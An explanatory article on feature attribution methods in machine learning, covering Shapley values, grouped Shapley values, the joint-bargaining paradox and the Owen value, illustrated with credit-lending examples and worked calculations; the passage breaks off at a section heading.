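# Feature attributions that change when features or outcomes are grouped differently

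## What is a feature attribution, and what can be grouped?

A feature attribution is a number that measures how much one input of a model contributed to one output. Banks, for instance, use statistical models to estimate the risk that a loan applicant will default (fail to repay). Each fact that goes into the model, such as income, card debt or a late payment, is a feature. Suppose the model puts the average applicant's risk at 8 percent and one applicant's at 20 percent. An attribution method divides the difference of 12 percentage points among the features, perhaps assigning 9 points to heavy card use, 5 to a recent late payment and minus 2 to a long credit history.

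US lenders have a legal reason to care about such scores. *Comment for 1002.9*, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official interpretation of the rule on credit notices, states that a lender must disclose the principal reasons for a denial and that listing more than four is unlikely to help the applicant. Lenders have begun to use models too complicated for anyone to read the reasons off directly. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) describes proposals to produce the notices with attribution methods.

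A feature attribution always depends on a comparison. The CFPB comment allows lenders to compare a rejected applicant either with people who scored at or just above the passing mark or with all applicants. This choice can change which feature contributes most. In *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, Sudjianto and Burakov (2026) simulated an applicant who had a recent serious late payment and was using 53 percent of the available card credit. They kept the applicant and the model the same but changed the comparison group. The late payment contributed most to the gap in scores when the group was a broad sample of applicants who had narrowly passed. Card use came first when the group was limited to those with more similar payment histories, who used 27 percent of their credit on average.

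The scores also depend on how the analyst divides the application into features. The analyst can treat card balance, credit limit and the ratio of the two as three features or as one, and their combined score may change with that choice.

### Filling in what is missing

To divide credit among features, an attribution method uses a value function, v(S), which gives what the model would output if only the features in the set S were available. v(S) is the model's actual output when S contains every feature and the baseline when S is empty.

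Most models do not accept inputs with missing features, so the absent features must be given values. A marginal value function, which many papers call interventional, draws these values from the population without regard to the known features and averages the model's outputs. A conditional, or observational, value function draws them only from cases that match the known features. A simpler option is to copy them from one fixed reference record.

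Suppose a model uses only income, and outputs 1 if it is high and 0 if it is low. Half of all applicants have a high income, half own a home, and 80 percent of homeowners have a high income. If we know only that an applicant owns a home, the marginal value function draws income at random from all applicants and gives 0.5, the same as the baseline. The conditional value function draws income from homeowners only and gives 0.8. The conditional function therefore gives home ownership some credit, although the model never uses it.

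In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) compared marginal and conditional scores on US health survey data. They trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size, leaving out body mass index. Body mass index had a marginal score of zero but a nonzero conditional score, because it correlates with features the model uses. The relative importance of those features fell under conditional scoring. According to *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (2024), marginal Shapley values are always zero for a feature the model ignores, even if the model isn't linear, but conditional ones may not be. However, marginal filling can feed the model impossible records, such as one whose balance, limit and ratio are inconsistent.

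Chen and colleagues argue that the right choice depends on the use. In a test on loan data, they ranked each applicant's features by score, set the top ones to their averages one at a time, and tracked the predicted risk. The risk fell much faster with the marginal ranking. This was nearly certain in advance, because in a linear model a feature's marginal score is its coefficient times its distance from the average, which is the change the test measures, but a rejected applicant would want to know about that change. In their other test, they simulated a drug response from 40 of 1,000 genes. The conditional ranking identified more of the 40, because conditional scores spread credit over correlated genes that the fitted model may have left out. The two value functions agree when the features are independent.

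### The Shapley value

Many attribution methods have a property called efficiency, which means that the scores sum to the output minus the baseline. In the loan example, the scores sum to 9 + 5 − 2 = 12. Methods with this property can still divide the total differently among the features.

The best-known division comes from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 for sharing a joint payoff among players. Let the features enter one at a time, in some order, and credit each with the change in v at the moment it enters. Then average over all possible orders. For n features the score of feature i is

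φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S that does not contain i, and |S| is the number of features in S. The fraction is the probability that exactly the members of S come before i in a random order.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) goes through the proof that this is the only rule with four properties. The rule satisfies efficiency, gives interchangeable features equal scores, and gives zero to any feature that never changes v. It is also linear, so the scores for a sum of two value functions are the sums of the separate scores.

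Two small functions illustrate the formula. Both use three yes/no features of a loan applicant: steady income (A), collateral (B) and a clean record (C). A cautious bank uses "all three", which outputs 1 (lend) if all three features are present and 0 otherwise. A more relaxed bank uses "two of three", which outputs 1 if at least two are present. The applicant in this example has all three features, and a feature that has not yet entered counts as "no". The features can enter in six orders, and the table lists the credit that each feature receives in each order.

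| Order of entry | "All three": credit to A, B, C | "Two of three": credit to A, B, C |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0, 0, 1 | 0, 1, 0 |
| A, C, B | 0, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 1 |
| B, A, C | 0, 0, 1 | 1, 0, 0 |
| B, C, A | 1, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 1 |
| C, A, B | 0, 1, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| C, B, A | 1, 0, 0 | 0, 1, 0 |
| Average | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 |

Under "all three", the last feature to enter gets all the credit because it completes the set, while under "two of three" the second feature to enter gets it all. Each feature is last in two of the six orders and second in two, so its average credit is 1/3 under both rules. In the formula for A, only S = {B, C} contributes under "all three", with weight 1/3, while S = {B} and S = {C} contribute under "two of three", with weight 1/6 each.

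The two functions give the same scores because their three features are interchangeable and the output goes from 0 to 1. Equal treatment and efficiency then force each score to be 1/3, whatever the output is when only some of the features are present. An applicant therefore cannot tell from the scores alone which of the two banks made the decision. But grouping A and B into a single unit lowers their combined credit in "all three" and raises it in "two of three".

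The shares also depend on the value function. Filling absent features by coin flips instead of with "no" raises the baseline to 1/8 for "all three" and 1/2 for "two of three", so the equal shares become 7/24 and 1/6.

### Additive scores and additive models

The word "additive" causes confusion in this field because it is used for both scores and models. Scores are additive if they sum to the output minus the baseline, which is the efficiency property again. A model is additive if its output is a sum of functions of one feature each, so that the effect of one feature never depends on another. Jullum, Redelmeier and Aas (2021), in *groupShapley*, use a looser definition for groups, in which each function in the sum involves the features of only one group. Features can then interact within a group but not across groups.

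A model can have additive scores without being additive. Sarpong and Commey use the example of the product x₁x₂ at the point where both features equal 1. With a baseline of zero for both, each feature gets a Shapley value of 1/2, and the two values add up to the output of 1. But changing only one feature from 0 to 1 leaves the product at 0. The average of x₁ and x₂, which is additive, gets the same scores, so the scores alone can't distinguish it from the product.

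The running examples have the same problem. Anyone who reads 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 as a description of the model will expect an output of 2/3 when two features are present, but "all three" outputs 0 and "two of three" outputs 1. Some researchers measure this mismatch with Shapley residuals. *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (2023) describes the residuals of marginal scores as capturing interactions, such as the product term in x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂.

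### Evidence and Bayesian networks

Some attributions measure evidence for a conclusion on a different scale, log-odds. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it does not. Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, so an even chance has log-odds of zero.

The weight of evidence, a measure popularized by the statistician I. J. Good, is how much a piece of evidence changes the log-odds of a hypothesis. By Bayes' rule, it equals the logarithm of how many times more probable the evidence is under the hypothesis than under its alternative. *From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability* (2021) gives the example of a cough that doubles the odds that a patient has flu, so its weight is log 2, or about 0.69. In a credit example from Sudjianto and Burakov, an applicant's card records raise the probability of default from 10 to 20 percent. The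 odds rise from 1/9 to 1/4, a factor of 2.25, so the weight is log 2.25, or about 0.81.

*Weight of Evidence as a Basis for Human-Oriented Explanations* (2019) writes the weight of two pieces of evidence together as the weight of the first plus the weight of the second given the first. The order may change each piece's share, but not the total. Sudjianto and Burakov imagine a credit file that records the same late payment twice. The entry the analyst reads first carries all the evidence, and the other adds nothing. Averaging over both orders gives each entry half. This average is the Shapley value, with the weight of evidence as the value function.

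A Shapley value computed from a model's log-odds can still differ from this one. Suppose the model's log-odds are equally likely to be 0 or 4, depending on the missing features. The average of the log-odds is 2, but Sudjianto and Burakov point out that averaging the probabilities and then converting the result to log-odds gives 1.05.

A Bayesian network is a graph of variables with probability tables that together define their joint distribution. *BayesL* (2025) uses a standard textbook example about students, whose variables include the difficulty of an exam, the student's intelligence and the grade. Arrows run from difficulty and intelligence to grade. The table for grade holds a probability for every combination of the other two, for example 0.3 for a medium grade when the exam is hard and the student is intelligent. Difficulty and intelligence have their own tables. If 40 percent of exams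 are hard and 30 percent of students are intelligent, the probability of a hard exam, an intelligent student and a medium grade is 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.036. The network can also be used to calculate the probability that the exam was hard given an observed grade, which is then called evidence.

### What can be grouped

The most familiar kind of grouping joins several features into one unit. Sudjianto and Burakov do this with balance, limit and the ratio of the two, since changing one alone would produce a record that no applicant could have. A partition divides all the features into groups, with each feature in exactly one group. Jullum and colleagues propose building partitions either by meaning (everything about a house's location, say) or by statistical dependence, and they acknowledge that there is no gold standard. One reason to group features is to reduce computation. The number of terms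 in the Shapley formula doubles with each extra feature, so going from 50 features to 5 groups cuts the work by a factor of more than ten trillion. The other reason is that 5 scores are easier to read than 50.

An analyst can also merge the values or pieces of a single input, such as by replacing an exact income with an income band or treating a sentence as a handful of phrases instead of twenty words. Replacing exact values with bands loses information. When Sudjianto and Burakov sort a feature's values into classes, the weight of evidence they estimate for each class is an average over that class. The average matches the weight of every exact value in the class only if all those values favor default equally strongly.

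Merging outcomes changes the question but not the inputs. A doctor choosing between flu, a cold and no illness can ask how strongly a cough supports flu over the other two, or how strongly it supports "flu or cold" over no illness, and the weight of evidence generally differs between the two questions. *Assessing Alignment and Stability of Feature Importance Explanations via Weight of Evidence* (Conti, Daka and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier method by Melis and colleagues that uses such groupings. The method starts with all possible classes, narrows them step by step to the predicted one, and computes a weight of evidence at each step.

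The last kind concerns features inside a model. To trace how a language model arrives at an output, researchers draw an attribution graph, a diagram of which internal features influenced which others. These graphs can be too large to read, so an analyst merges features that appear to play the same role into one node, called a supernode. Unlike the fields in a loan application, internal features don't come with labels, so the analyst has to work out what each one represents before deciding which ones belong together.

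## Why does a group's score differ from the sum of its members' scores?

An analyst can score a group of features in two ways. The first is to compute a Shapley value for every feature and add up the values of the group's members. Jullum and colleagues call the result post-grouped Shapley, and a plainer name is the summed Shapley value. The second is to treat each group as a single unit and use the ordinary Shapley formula with groups in place of features. The groups enter one at a time, with all their members at once. A group's score is the average change in the output when it enters, taken over all possible orders, and is called the group Shapley value.

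In the example of the two banks, suppose steady income (A) and collateral (B) are merged into one group, "finances", and the clean record (C) stays on its own. Each feature had a Shapley value of 1/3 under both banks' rules, so the summed value of finances is 2/3 under both. The group Shapley value instead averages over the two orders in which finances and the clean record can enter. At the cautious bank, whichever enters second completes the set and gets all the credit, so each averages 1/2. At the relaxed bank, finances are enough for a loan without the clean record, but the clean record is not enough without finances. The output therefore changes from 0 to 1 when finances enter, in either order, which gives finances a value of 1 and the clean record a value of 0.

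| | Summed value of finances | Group value of finances | Clean record, before merging | Clean record, after merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "All three" | 2/3 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| "Two of three" | 2/3 | 1 | 1/3 | 0 |

Merging A and B removes every order in which C enters between them. At the relaxed bank, C received credit only in those orders, so its score falls to zero. At the cautious bank, the last feature to enter receives the credit. A or B was last in four of the original six orders, but the merged pair is last in only one of two.

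### Interaction terms

A general formula for the gap requires breaking the output into pieces. The interaction term d(T) is the part of the output that appears only when all the features in the set T are present together. For a single feature, it is the change in output when that feature alone is present. For a pair, it is the change when both are present, minus the terms of the two single features. Continuing upward through larger sets gives

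v(S) − v(∅) = Σ d(T), summed over every non-empty set T inside S.

Game theorists call these terms Harsanyi dividends, after the economist John Harsanyi. *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Symbolic Concepts* (2023) uses them to measure interactions between a neural network's input variables.

"All three" has one nonzero term, d({A, B, C}) = 1, while "Two of three" has four. Any two features are enough for a loan but one alone is not, so each pair has a term of 1. The three pair terms add up to 3, but the output with all features present is only 1, so the three-way term must be −2 to correct for counting the same loan three times.

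The Shapley value divides each interaction term equally among the features in it. Besner (2021) uses this formula to study mergers in *Disjointly and jointly productive players and the Shapley value*. *Grouped Feature Importance and Combined Features Effect Plot* (2021) gives the same rule as a sum: a feature's own effect, plus half of each pair term it belongs to, plus a third of each three-way term, and so on. Feature A in "two of three" gets 1/2 + 1/2 − 2/3 = 1/3, as before.

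After merging, a term d(T) appears once every group with a member in T has entered. Let k(T) be the number of such groups. None of them can produce the term without the others, so each gets an equal share, 1/k(T). The summed value instead gives group G a share in proportion to how many members of T it contains. The gap is the difference between these two shares, added up over all the terms:

group value − summed value = Σ d(T) × [ 1/k(T) − (share of T's members that lie in G) ]

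where the sum runs over every set T with at least one member in G.

In "all three", the only term involves two groups, and two of its three members belong to finances. The gap is 1 × (1/2 − 2/3) = −1/6, so the members' scores sum to 2/3 but the group's score is 1/2. The terms of "two of three" for finances are as follows.

| Set T | d(T) | 1/k(T) | Share of T in finances | Contribution to the gap |
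|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| A, C | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| B, C | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| A, B, C | −2 | 1/2 | 2/3 | +1/3 |

The total of +1/3 takes the score from 2/3 to 1.

When features are merged into groups, a positive term moves credit away from a group that holds more than an equal share of the term's features, and a negative term moves credit toward it. The shift can be large when the features are split unevenly. If a term involves ten features, nine in one group and one in another, merging cuts the larger group's share of that term from 90 percent to 50.

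*Merging and splitting in cooperative games* (Knudsen and Østerdal, 2005) gives two examples that fit the formula. In the first, sets of one, two, three and four players are worth 1, 3, 6 and 9. Any two players have a combined Shapley value of 9/2, which rises to 14/3 if they merge. The four-way interaction term is −1, and the pair receives half of it when separate but a third when merged, so the gap is −1 × (1/3 − 1/2) = +1/6. The second example has three players, and sets of one and two are worth 1 and 2. If all three together are worth 6, the three-way term is +3 and merging two players lowers their total from 4 to 3.5. In both games a player's contribution never falls as the set it joins grows, so knowing only that features reinforce one another in this sense is not enough to predict whether grouping will raise or lower a score.

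### A zero gap does not mean that groups act separately

An interaction between two features never creates a gap between a group's score and the sum of its members' scores. Either way, a group gets the whole term if it contains both features and half if it contains only one. A three-way term creates a gap only when two of its features share a group and the third is elsewhere. Larger terms leave no gap if their features are spread evenly over the groups they touch, such as two in each of two groups.

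A group's score can equal the sum of its members' scores even when the groups affect each other. Suppose a third bank ignores collateral and lends only to applicants with both a steady income and a clean record. Finances score 1/2 by either method, but they make no difference at this bank unless the applicant has a clean record. The two scores can also agree because gaps from different terms cancel.

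The gap is therefore a poor measure of interaction, although a similar comparison is standard. *Game-Theoretic Understanding of Misclassification* (2022) defines the interaction between two players as the Shapley value of the merged pair minus the value each member would have if the other were absent from the game. The gap differs because it subtracts the values the members have when both are in the game. At the cautious bank, A and B each have a value of 0 without the other, so the interaction is 1/2 − 0 − 0 = 1/2, while the gap is −1/6. At the relaxed bank, A without B would need C and split the credit with it, as would B without A, so the interaction is 1 − 1/2 − 1/2 = 0, while the gap is +1/3.

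### When the two scores must agree

Jullum and colleagues prove that a group's Shapley value equals the sum of its members' values when the model is a sum of functions that each use the features of only one group, and the groups are statistically independent of one another. Both scores then equal the output of the group's function minus that function's average. Each feature's Shapley value is also simpler, because it depends only on the features in its group.

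The same theorem follows quickly from the interaction terms. Under these conditions, learning about one group changes neither another group's contribution nor the values we expect its features to take. Each interaction term therefore involves only one group, and that group receives the whole term whether we score it as a unit or add up its members' scores.

The theorem requires the groups to be independent because Jullum and colleagues use the conditional value function, under which knowing a feature in one group can change the expected contribution of another group. This can't happen with a marginal value function. So if the model is a sum of terms that each depend on only one group, a group's score equals the sum of its members' scores, however strongly the groups are correlated.

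A small linear model illustrates the effect of correlation. Let the output be x₁ + x₂ + x₃, where the features are jointly normal, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and every pair has a correlation of 0.5. Suppose all three equal 1. If only one is known, the others each have an expected value of 0.5, so the conditional value function is 1 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 2. If two are known, the third has an expected value of 2/3, for a total of 8/3. If all three are known, the output is 3. The interaction terms are therefore 2 for each feature, −4/3 for each pair and +1 for the three together. The separate scores of the first two features sum to 2, but if we merge them, the group's score is 11/6.

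The model contains no interactions. The three-way term arises because the features carry overlapping information, and each added feature provides less new information about those still missing. With a marginal value function, both scores would be 2.

For a merger of two features, Besner gives a weaker condition. Two players are "disjointly productive" if neither one's contribution ever depends on whether the other is present. Merging them changes neither their total score nor any other player's score. In terms of features, every interaction term that contains both must be zero, but each may interact with any of the other features.

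Jullum and colleagues acknowledge that real models rarely meet their two conditions. They also point out that the conditions are sufficient but not necessary. The third bank is an example, since its rule is not a sum over groups but the scores still agree.

### How the gap behaves in simulations

To find out what happens when the conditions fail, Jullum and colleagues simulated ten normally distributed features, setting the correlation between every pair to 0, 0.1, 0.3, 0.7 or 0.9. They grouped the features either into three groups (of four, four and two) or into five pairs. For 100 test cases, they computed each group's value and the sum of its members' values, then averaged the absolute differences between the two. They rescaled each model's output to a standard deviation of 1 so that the differences would be comparable across models.

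The first experiments used three linear models. The simplest was a weighted sum of the ten features. Another added products of features in the same group, and the last added seven products of features in different groups, such as x₁x₅. In all three models, stronger correlation between features increased the gap between a group's score and the sum of its members' scores, but the cross-group products alone did not increase it.

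The formula explains both results. When the features are independent, each product creates an interaction term for only two features, and such terms cannot make a group's score differ from the sum of its members' scores. Correlation creates terms that involve three or more features, as in the small example above, even in a plain weighted sum.

The gaps tended to be larger with three groups than with five pairs. Jullum and colleagues suggest that having more features per group may add variance to the summed values. A more specific reason may be that the three groups, of four, four and two features, divide more sets of features unevenly. A three-way term creates a gap only if two of its features are in one group and the third is in another. Of the 120 possible sets of three features, the three groups split 80 this way and the pairs split 40. The term involving all ten features also creates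 a gap with the three groups, but not with the five pairs, because each pair contains a fifth of its features.

In another experiment, the researchers held the correlation within groups at 0.87 and varied only the correlation between groups. The gap between a group's score and the sum of its members' scores was small when the between-group correlation was small, even though features within each group were strongly dependent. With three groups, the gap grew with any increase in between-group correlation, but with five pairs, only a strong correlation made a difference. This fits the theorem, which allows any dependence among features within a group.

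The researchers repeated the simulation with generalized additive models, which add up curved functions of the features rather than straight lines. Each feature contributed its cosine, and pairs of features a and b contributed ab + ab² + a²b. Without these pair terms, or with pairs only inside groups, the gaps behaved much as in the linear models. With pairs across groups, however, the gap was large even for independent features and did not seem to grow with correlation. This result is harder to explain, and Jullum and colleagues attribute it to the non-linear interactions between groups.

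According to the formula, that gap should be exactly zero. Each term of the function involves only two features, however curved the function is. If the features are independent and only a is known, the average of ab + ab² + a²b over all values of b is a. Filling in missing features therefore never introduces a third feature, and there are no interaction terms with more than two features.

Sampling error should account for gaps of no more than a few hundredths. The researchers estimated each value of v(S) from 1,000 random draws, so their gaps were not exactly zero even when both conditions held. Knowing some features cannot, on average, make the output more variable, and the output's standard deviation was 1, so the typical error in each estimate was at most about 1/√1000, or 0.03. Sampling error would also affect the other models, whose gaps with independent features were small.

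Alternatively, the computed model may have differed from the printed one. The paper gives exact functions but also describes fitting the models, and a model fitted to simulated data could take another form. But a standard additive model with terms for pairs has no three-way terms either. A transformation applied to the whole sum would create them, but it should also have produced a gap in the purely additive model. The published description is not enough to determine which explanation is correct. Until someone reruns the experiment, it is weak evidence that curved interactions between two features can make a group's score differ from the sum of its members' scores, because this is algebraically impossible for the function as printed.

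### The joint-bargaining paradox

Game theorists encountered the same puzzle decades before anyone grouped the inputs of a model. Suppose three people can share $300, but only if all of them agree on how to divide it. This is the "all three" example with money in place of credit. An equal split gives each person $100. If two of them bargain as one party, an equal split gives each party $150, so the pair gets $50 less than the $200 they would have received separately. Harsanyi described this effect in 1977, and it became known as the joint-bargaining paradox or the Harsanyi paradox.

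As Besner notes, Harsanyi observed that a group's score can differ from the sum of its members' scores under any rule that distributes the whole amount and treats interchangeable players equally, not only under the Shapley value. If n indispensable players share a total of 1, two of them together receive 2/n before merging and 1/(n − 1) afterward, which is less whenever n is greater than two.

Vidal-Puga (2005), in *The Harsanyi paradox and the "right to talk" in bargaining among coalitions*, takes up Chae and Heidhues's explanation that players who merge exchange several rights to talk for a single one, which strengthens the outsiders. In Vidal-Puga's bargaining model, a right to talk is a chance to make a proposal. If larger coalitions get proportionally more chances, their members keep the rights they had.

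Joining can also raise the features' combined score. At the relaxed bank, the features are like three equal shareholders who decide by majority vote, so two who always vote together control the company. *Nash bargaining solution with coalitions and the joint bargaining paradox* likewise finds that forming a coalition does not benefit its members in pure bargaining, where everyone must agree, but can benefit them in other situations.

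Changing the worth of one coalition can reverse whether two players gain by bargaining as one, as in a three-player example that Vidal-Puga takes from Krasa, Temimi and Yannelis. When everyone has the same information, players 1 and 2 can earn 2.5 without player 3, and bargaining as one raises their combined share of the total from about 2.44 to 2.50. When the players hold different private information, the pair can earn only 2 without player 3, and bargaining as one lowers their share from about 2.27 to 2.25. Only the pair's worth differs between the two cases, but this difference changes the three-way interaction term from −3/8 to +1/8, and the gap between the pair's joint share and the sum of their separate shares changes sign too.

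One proposed remedy is to weight each group by its size. *The axiomatic approach to three values in games with coalition structure* (Gómez-Rúa and Vidal-Puga, 2008) studies two such rules. When all players are indispensable, both rules give every player the same amount regardless of the grouping. At the cautious bank, finances would count double, and their score would return to 2/3. The journal version of the bargaining paper (Vidal-Puga, 2012) reports that these weights remove the paradox for all convex games, those in which a player's contribution never falls as the coalition grows.

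Size weights remove the gap at one bank but not at the relaxed bank, where finances secure the loan by themselves and the clean record adds nothing to them. Once the two financial features are merged, there is no joint credit to divide, so the weights have no effect and finances still get 1 instead of 2/3.

Derks and Tijs, in *On merge properties of the Shapley value*, give conditions under which merging is beneficial and report on two classes of games from telecommunications. However, Knudsen and Østerdal prove that players will sometimes gain by merging or splitting up under any rule that divides the whole total and doesn't depend on players' names.

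Features have no interests and lose nothing by being grouped, so the puzzle has a different meaning for them. The concern is that the analyst's choice of units may give the reader of an explanation a misleading idea of the model.

### The case for the group Shapley value

Jullum and colleagues recommend the group value and see no reason to prefer the sum. They argue on theoretical grounds that the group value has all the usual Shapley properties at the level of groups. Only one rule has all of those properties, so the sum must violate at least one of them whenever it differs from the group value.

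The two banks illustrate the violations. At the cautious bank, neither finances nor the clean record has any effect without the other, so the two units are interchangeable and should get equal scores, but summing gives finances 2/3 and the clean record 1/3. At the relaxed bank, the clean record never changes the output when the finances enter as a block, so it should get zero, but summing gives it 1/3.

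This argument depends on treating groups as the units. The clean record does make a difference at the relaxed bank for an applicant who has a steady income but no collateral. The group value ignores this case because it only compares cases where income and collateral are both present or both absent. Ignoring such mixed cases seems right for a card balance and the ratio computed from it, since neither can change alone, but it is harder to defend for income and collateral, because an applicant can easily have one without the other. The sum also has an axiomatic defense, which starts from the requirement that regrouping other features should not change a group's score.

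The practical argument for scoring groups directly is that it takes less computation. Summing members' scores requires a Shapley value for every feature, which grouping was meant to avoid. Jullum and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts car insurance claims from 23 features. An exact calculation for individual features would involve about 8.4 million feature sets. They sorted the features into personal information, track record and car information, which reduced the number of sets to eight. For one driver, who had lost his licence within the past seven years and had ten points on his record, the explanation consisted of three numbers and showed that his track record substantially raised his predicted risk.

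Grouping does not always make an exact calculation practical. In the companion paper *Efficient and simple prediction explanations with groupShapley*, Jullum, Redelmeier and Aas explain a model that uses gene activity to distinguish patients with inflammatory bowel disease from healthy people. They reduced 4,834 genes to 23 groups with known biological roles. But 23 groups form 8.4 million sets, just as 23 features do, so they sampled 5,000 sets and accepted some error. Their software package, shapr, switches by default to gradual approximation above five features or groups, according to its manual on CRAN, the main archive for R packages.

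The argument about computing time also depends on the model. For models made of decision trees, the TreeSHAP algorithm computes individual Shapley values quickly, and adding them up takes almost no time. Jullum and colleagues object that TreeSHAP's results can be very inaccurate when features depend on one another.

Grouping is also useful for features that exist only because of how the software stores data. A model may store a car's type as a series of yes/no columns, one for each type. Grouping the columns replaces unhelpful separate scores, such as one for "is not a minivan", with a single score for the car's type.

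The analyst loses detail by scoring only groups. Jullum and colleagues consider this a strength in most situations, because it keeps the reader's attention on the larger picture, and they suggest leaving a few features of special interest ungrouped. They know of no general way to compute individual scores from group scores or the reverse. The two banks show that no such method can exist, since their individual scores are identical but their group scores differ. An analyst who has only group values needs an additional rule to determine how much of the finances' score belongs to income. Applying the Shapley value again within the group gives the Owen value.

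## How does the Owen value divide credit within groups?

The Owen value, which the game theorist Guillermo Owen proposed in 1977, scores individual features while taking their groups into account. There are two ways to calculate it, and they always give the same result.

### Averaging over fewer orders

Like the Shapley value, the Owen value is an average over orders of entry, but it uses only the orders in which each group's members enter consecutively (Fulop, 2024, *Levels Structures for Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*). When income (A) and collateral (B) are grouped as finances and the clean record (C) is on its own, four of the six orders remain.

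| Order of entry | "All three": credit to A, B, C | "Two of three": credit to A, B, C |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0, 0, 1 | 0, 1, 0 |
| B, A, C | 0, 0, 1 | 1, 0, 0 |
| C, A, B | 0, 1, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| C, B, A | 1, 0, 0 | 0, 1, 0 |
| Average | 1/4, 1/4, 1/2 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 |

The full formula appears in Miroshnikov, Kotsiopoulos and colleagues (2021), in *Mutual information-based group explainers with coalition structure for machine learning model explanations*. Let there be m groups, and let feature i belong to group G, which has g members. Then

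Owᵢ = Σ Σ [ r! (m − r − 1)! / m! ] × [ t! (g − t − 1)! / g! ] × [ v(Q ∪ T ∪ {i}) − v(Q ∪ T) ]

The first sum runs over every collection R of the other groups, and the second over every set T of the other members of G. R contains r groups, T contains t features, and Q contains every feature in R's groups. The first fraction is the probability that exactly the groups in R come before G when the groups enter in random order. The second is the probability that exactly the members of T come before i within G. Every other group is therefore either entirely present or absent, while G can be partly present.

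For income, m and g are both 2, so each fraction is 1/2 and each of the four combinations has a weight of 1/4. Under "all three", income changes the output only when collateral and the clean record are both present, so it gets 1/4. Under "two of three", it changes the output in the two combinations where exactly one of them is present, so it gets 1/2.

Leaving out the mixed cases also reduces computation. With 50 features in five groups of ten, the formula for one feature has 8,192 terms, compared with about 563 trillion for the ordinary Shapley value. If that is still too many, an analyst can estimate the score by sampling. *Approximation of group explainers with coalition structure using Monte Carlo sampling* (Kotsiopoulos, Miroshnikov and colleagues, 2023) describes a method in which each draw combines a set of groups, a set of other features from the same group as the one being scored,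 and a background record. This avoids averaging over the whole background dataset for every set of features.

### Dividing the credit twice

Gómez-Rúa and Vidal-Puga describe Owen's approach as applying the Shapley value twice. The first application divides the output among the groups, which gives the group Shapley values. The second divides each group's score among its members, which requires knowing what each subset of the members is worth. Owen defines that worth as the score the subset would get in the division among groups if the rest of its own group were absent.

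At the relaxed bank, finances have a group score of 1. Without collateral, a loan would require both income and the clean record, so income would get 1/2. By the same reasoning, collateral would get 1/2 without income. These amounts add up to the group score, so each feature keeps its 1/2. At the cautious bank, income without collateral never leads to a loan and is worth 0, as is collateral without income. They therefore split the group score of 1/2 equally, and each gets 1/4.

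Members of a group can also get unequal scores. In the earlier example, the bank ignores collateral and lends to anyone with a steady income and a clean record. Finances score 1/2 as a group. Income would still score 1/2 if it were the only feature in that group, whereas collateral on its own would score 0. The Owen values are therefore 1/2 for income, 0 for collateral and 1/2 for the clean record.

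The same bank shows a drawback of weighting groups by size, which removed the joint-bargaining paradox at the cautious bank. The finances group would count double even though one of its two features has no effect. Gómez-Rúa and Vidal-Puga work through an equivalent game, in which one size-weighted rule would raise income's score from 1/2 to 2/3, and the other would give income 7/12 and the useless collateral 1/12. They quote an analogy from the game theorists Hart and Kurz, in which a negotiator gains leverage by having to check with a spouse. That effect may be realistic for people, but in an explanation it would let an analyst inflate a feature's score by grouping it with irrelevant ones. The Owen value does not change when a group gains a member that never affects the output.

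### What changes relative to the Shapley value

The interaction terms from the previous section give a shorter formula. Instead of splitting each term d(T) equally among all the features in T, the Owen value first splits it equally among the k(T) groups that T touches, and then among T's members within each group:

Owᵢ = Σ d(T) / [ k(T) × (number of T's members in i's group) ]

where the sum runs over every set T that contains i. In "two of three", income gets 1/2 from its pair term with collateral, 1/2 from its pair term with the clean record, and −2 × 1/4 from the three-way term, for a total of 1/2.

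The Owen value always splits a pair term equally between its two features, whether or not they share a group. The Owen and Shapley values can therefore differ only if some interaction term involves at least three features. According to the documentation of SHAP, a widely used open-source library for Shapley-based explanations, the two are equal for linear models. With marginal filling, they are equal for any model that is a sum of functions of one or two features each, but with conditional filling they can differ even for a linear model. In the earlier example of three correlated features, each has a Shapley value of 1, but grouping the first two gives Owen values of 11/12, 11/12 and 7/6.

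### Which axioms single it out

Gómez-Rúa and Vidal-Puga prove that the Owen value is the only rule with six particular properties. Two of them, efficiency and linearity, carry over from the Shapley value. Two others limit how groups affect one another. Removing a group whose members never change the output must not change the scores outside it, and neither must a change inside a group that leaves the whole group's contribution the same. Another property requires that, for any two members of the same group, removing the first changes the second's score by as much as removing the second changes the first's.

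The sixth property requires that, when every feature is necessary, each feature's score be inversely proportional to the size of its group. Together with efficiency, this makes the score 1 divided by the product of the number of groups and the size of the feature's group. At the cautious bank, income scores 1/(2 × 2) and the clean record scores 1/(2 × 1). Gómez-Rúa and Vidal-Puga call the equal treatment of groups one of the Owen value's most controversial properties. Replacing the sixth property with a requirement that all necessary features score equally leads to a size-weighted rule.

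*Owen-based Semantics and Hierarchy-Aware Explanation (O-Shap)* (Zhou, Xiao and Weng, 2026) gives a shorter list of conditions. It keeps efficiency and linearity, requires equal scores for interchangeable features within a group, and requires a score of zero for every member of a group that has no effect as a whole. But the symmetry condition, as written, tests whether two features are interchangeable using only sets of features from their own group. At the bank that ignores collateral, neither income nor collateral has any effect without the clean record, so the condition would force their scores to be equal, whereas the Owen value gives income 1/2 and collateral 0. The conditions therefore cannot characterize the Owen value unless the symmetry test also includes features from other groups.

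### Agreement within one hierarchy

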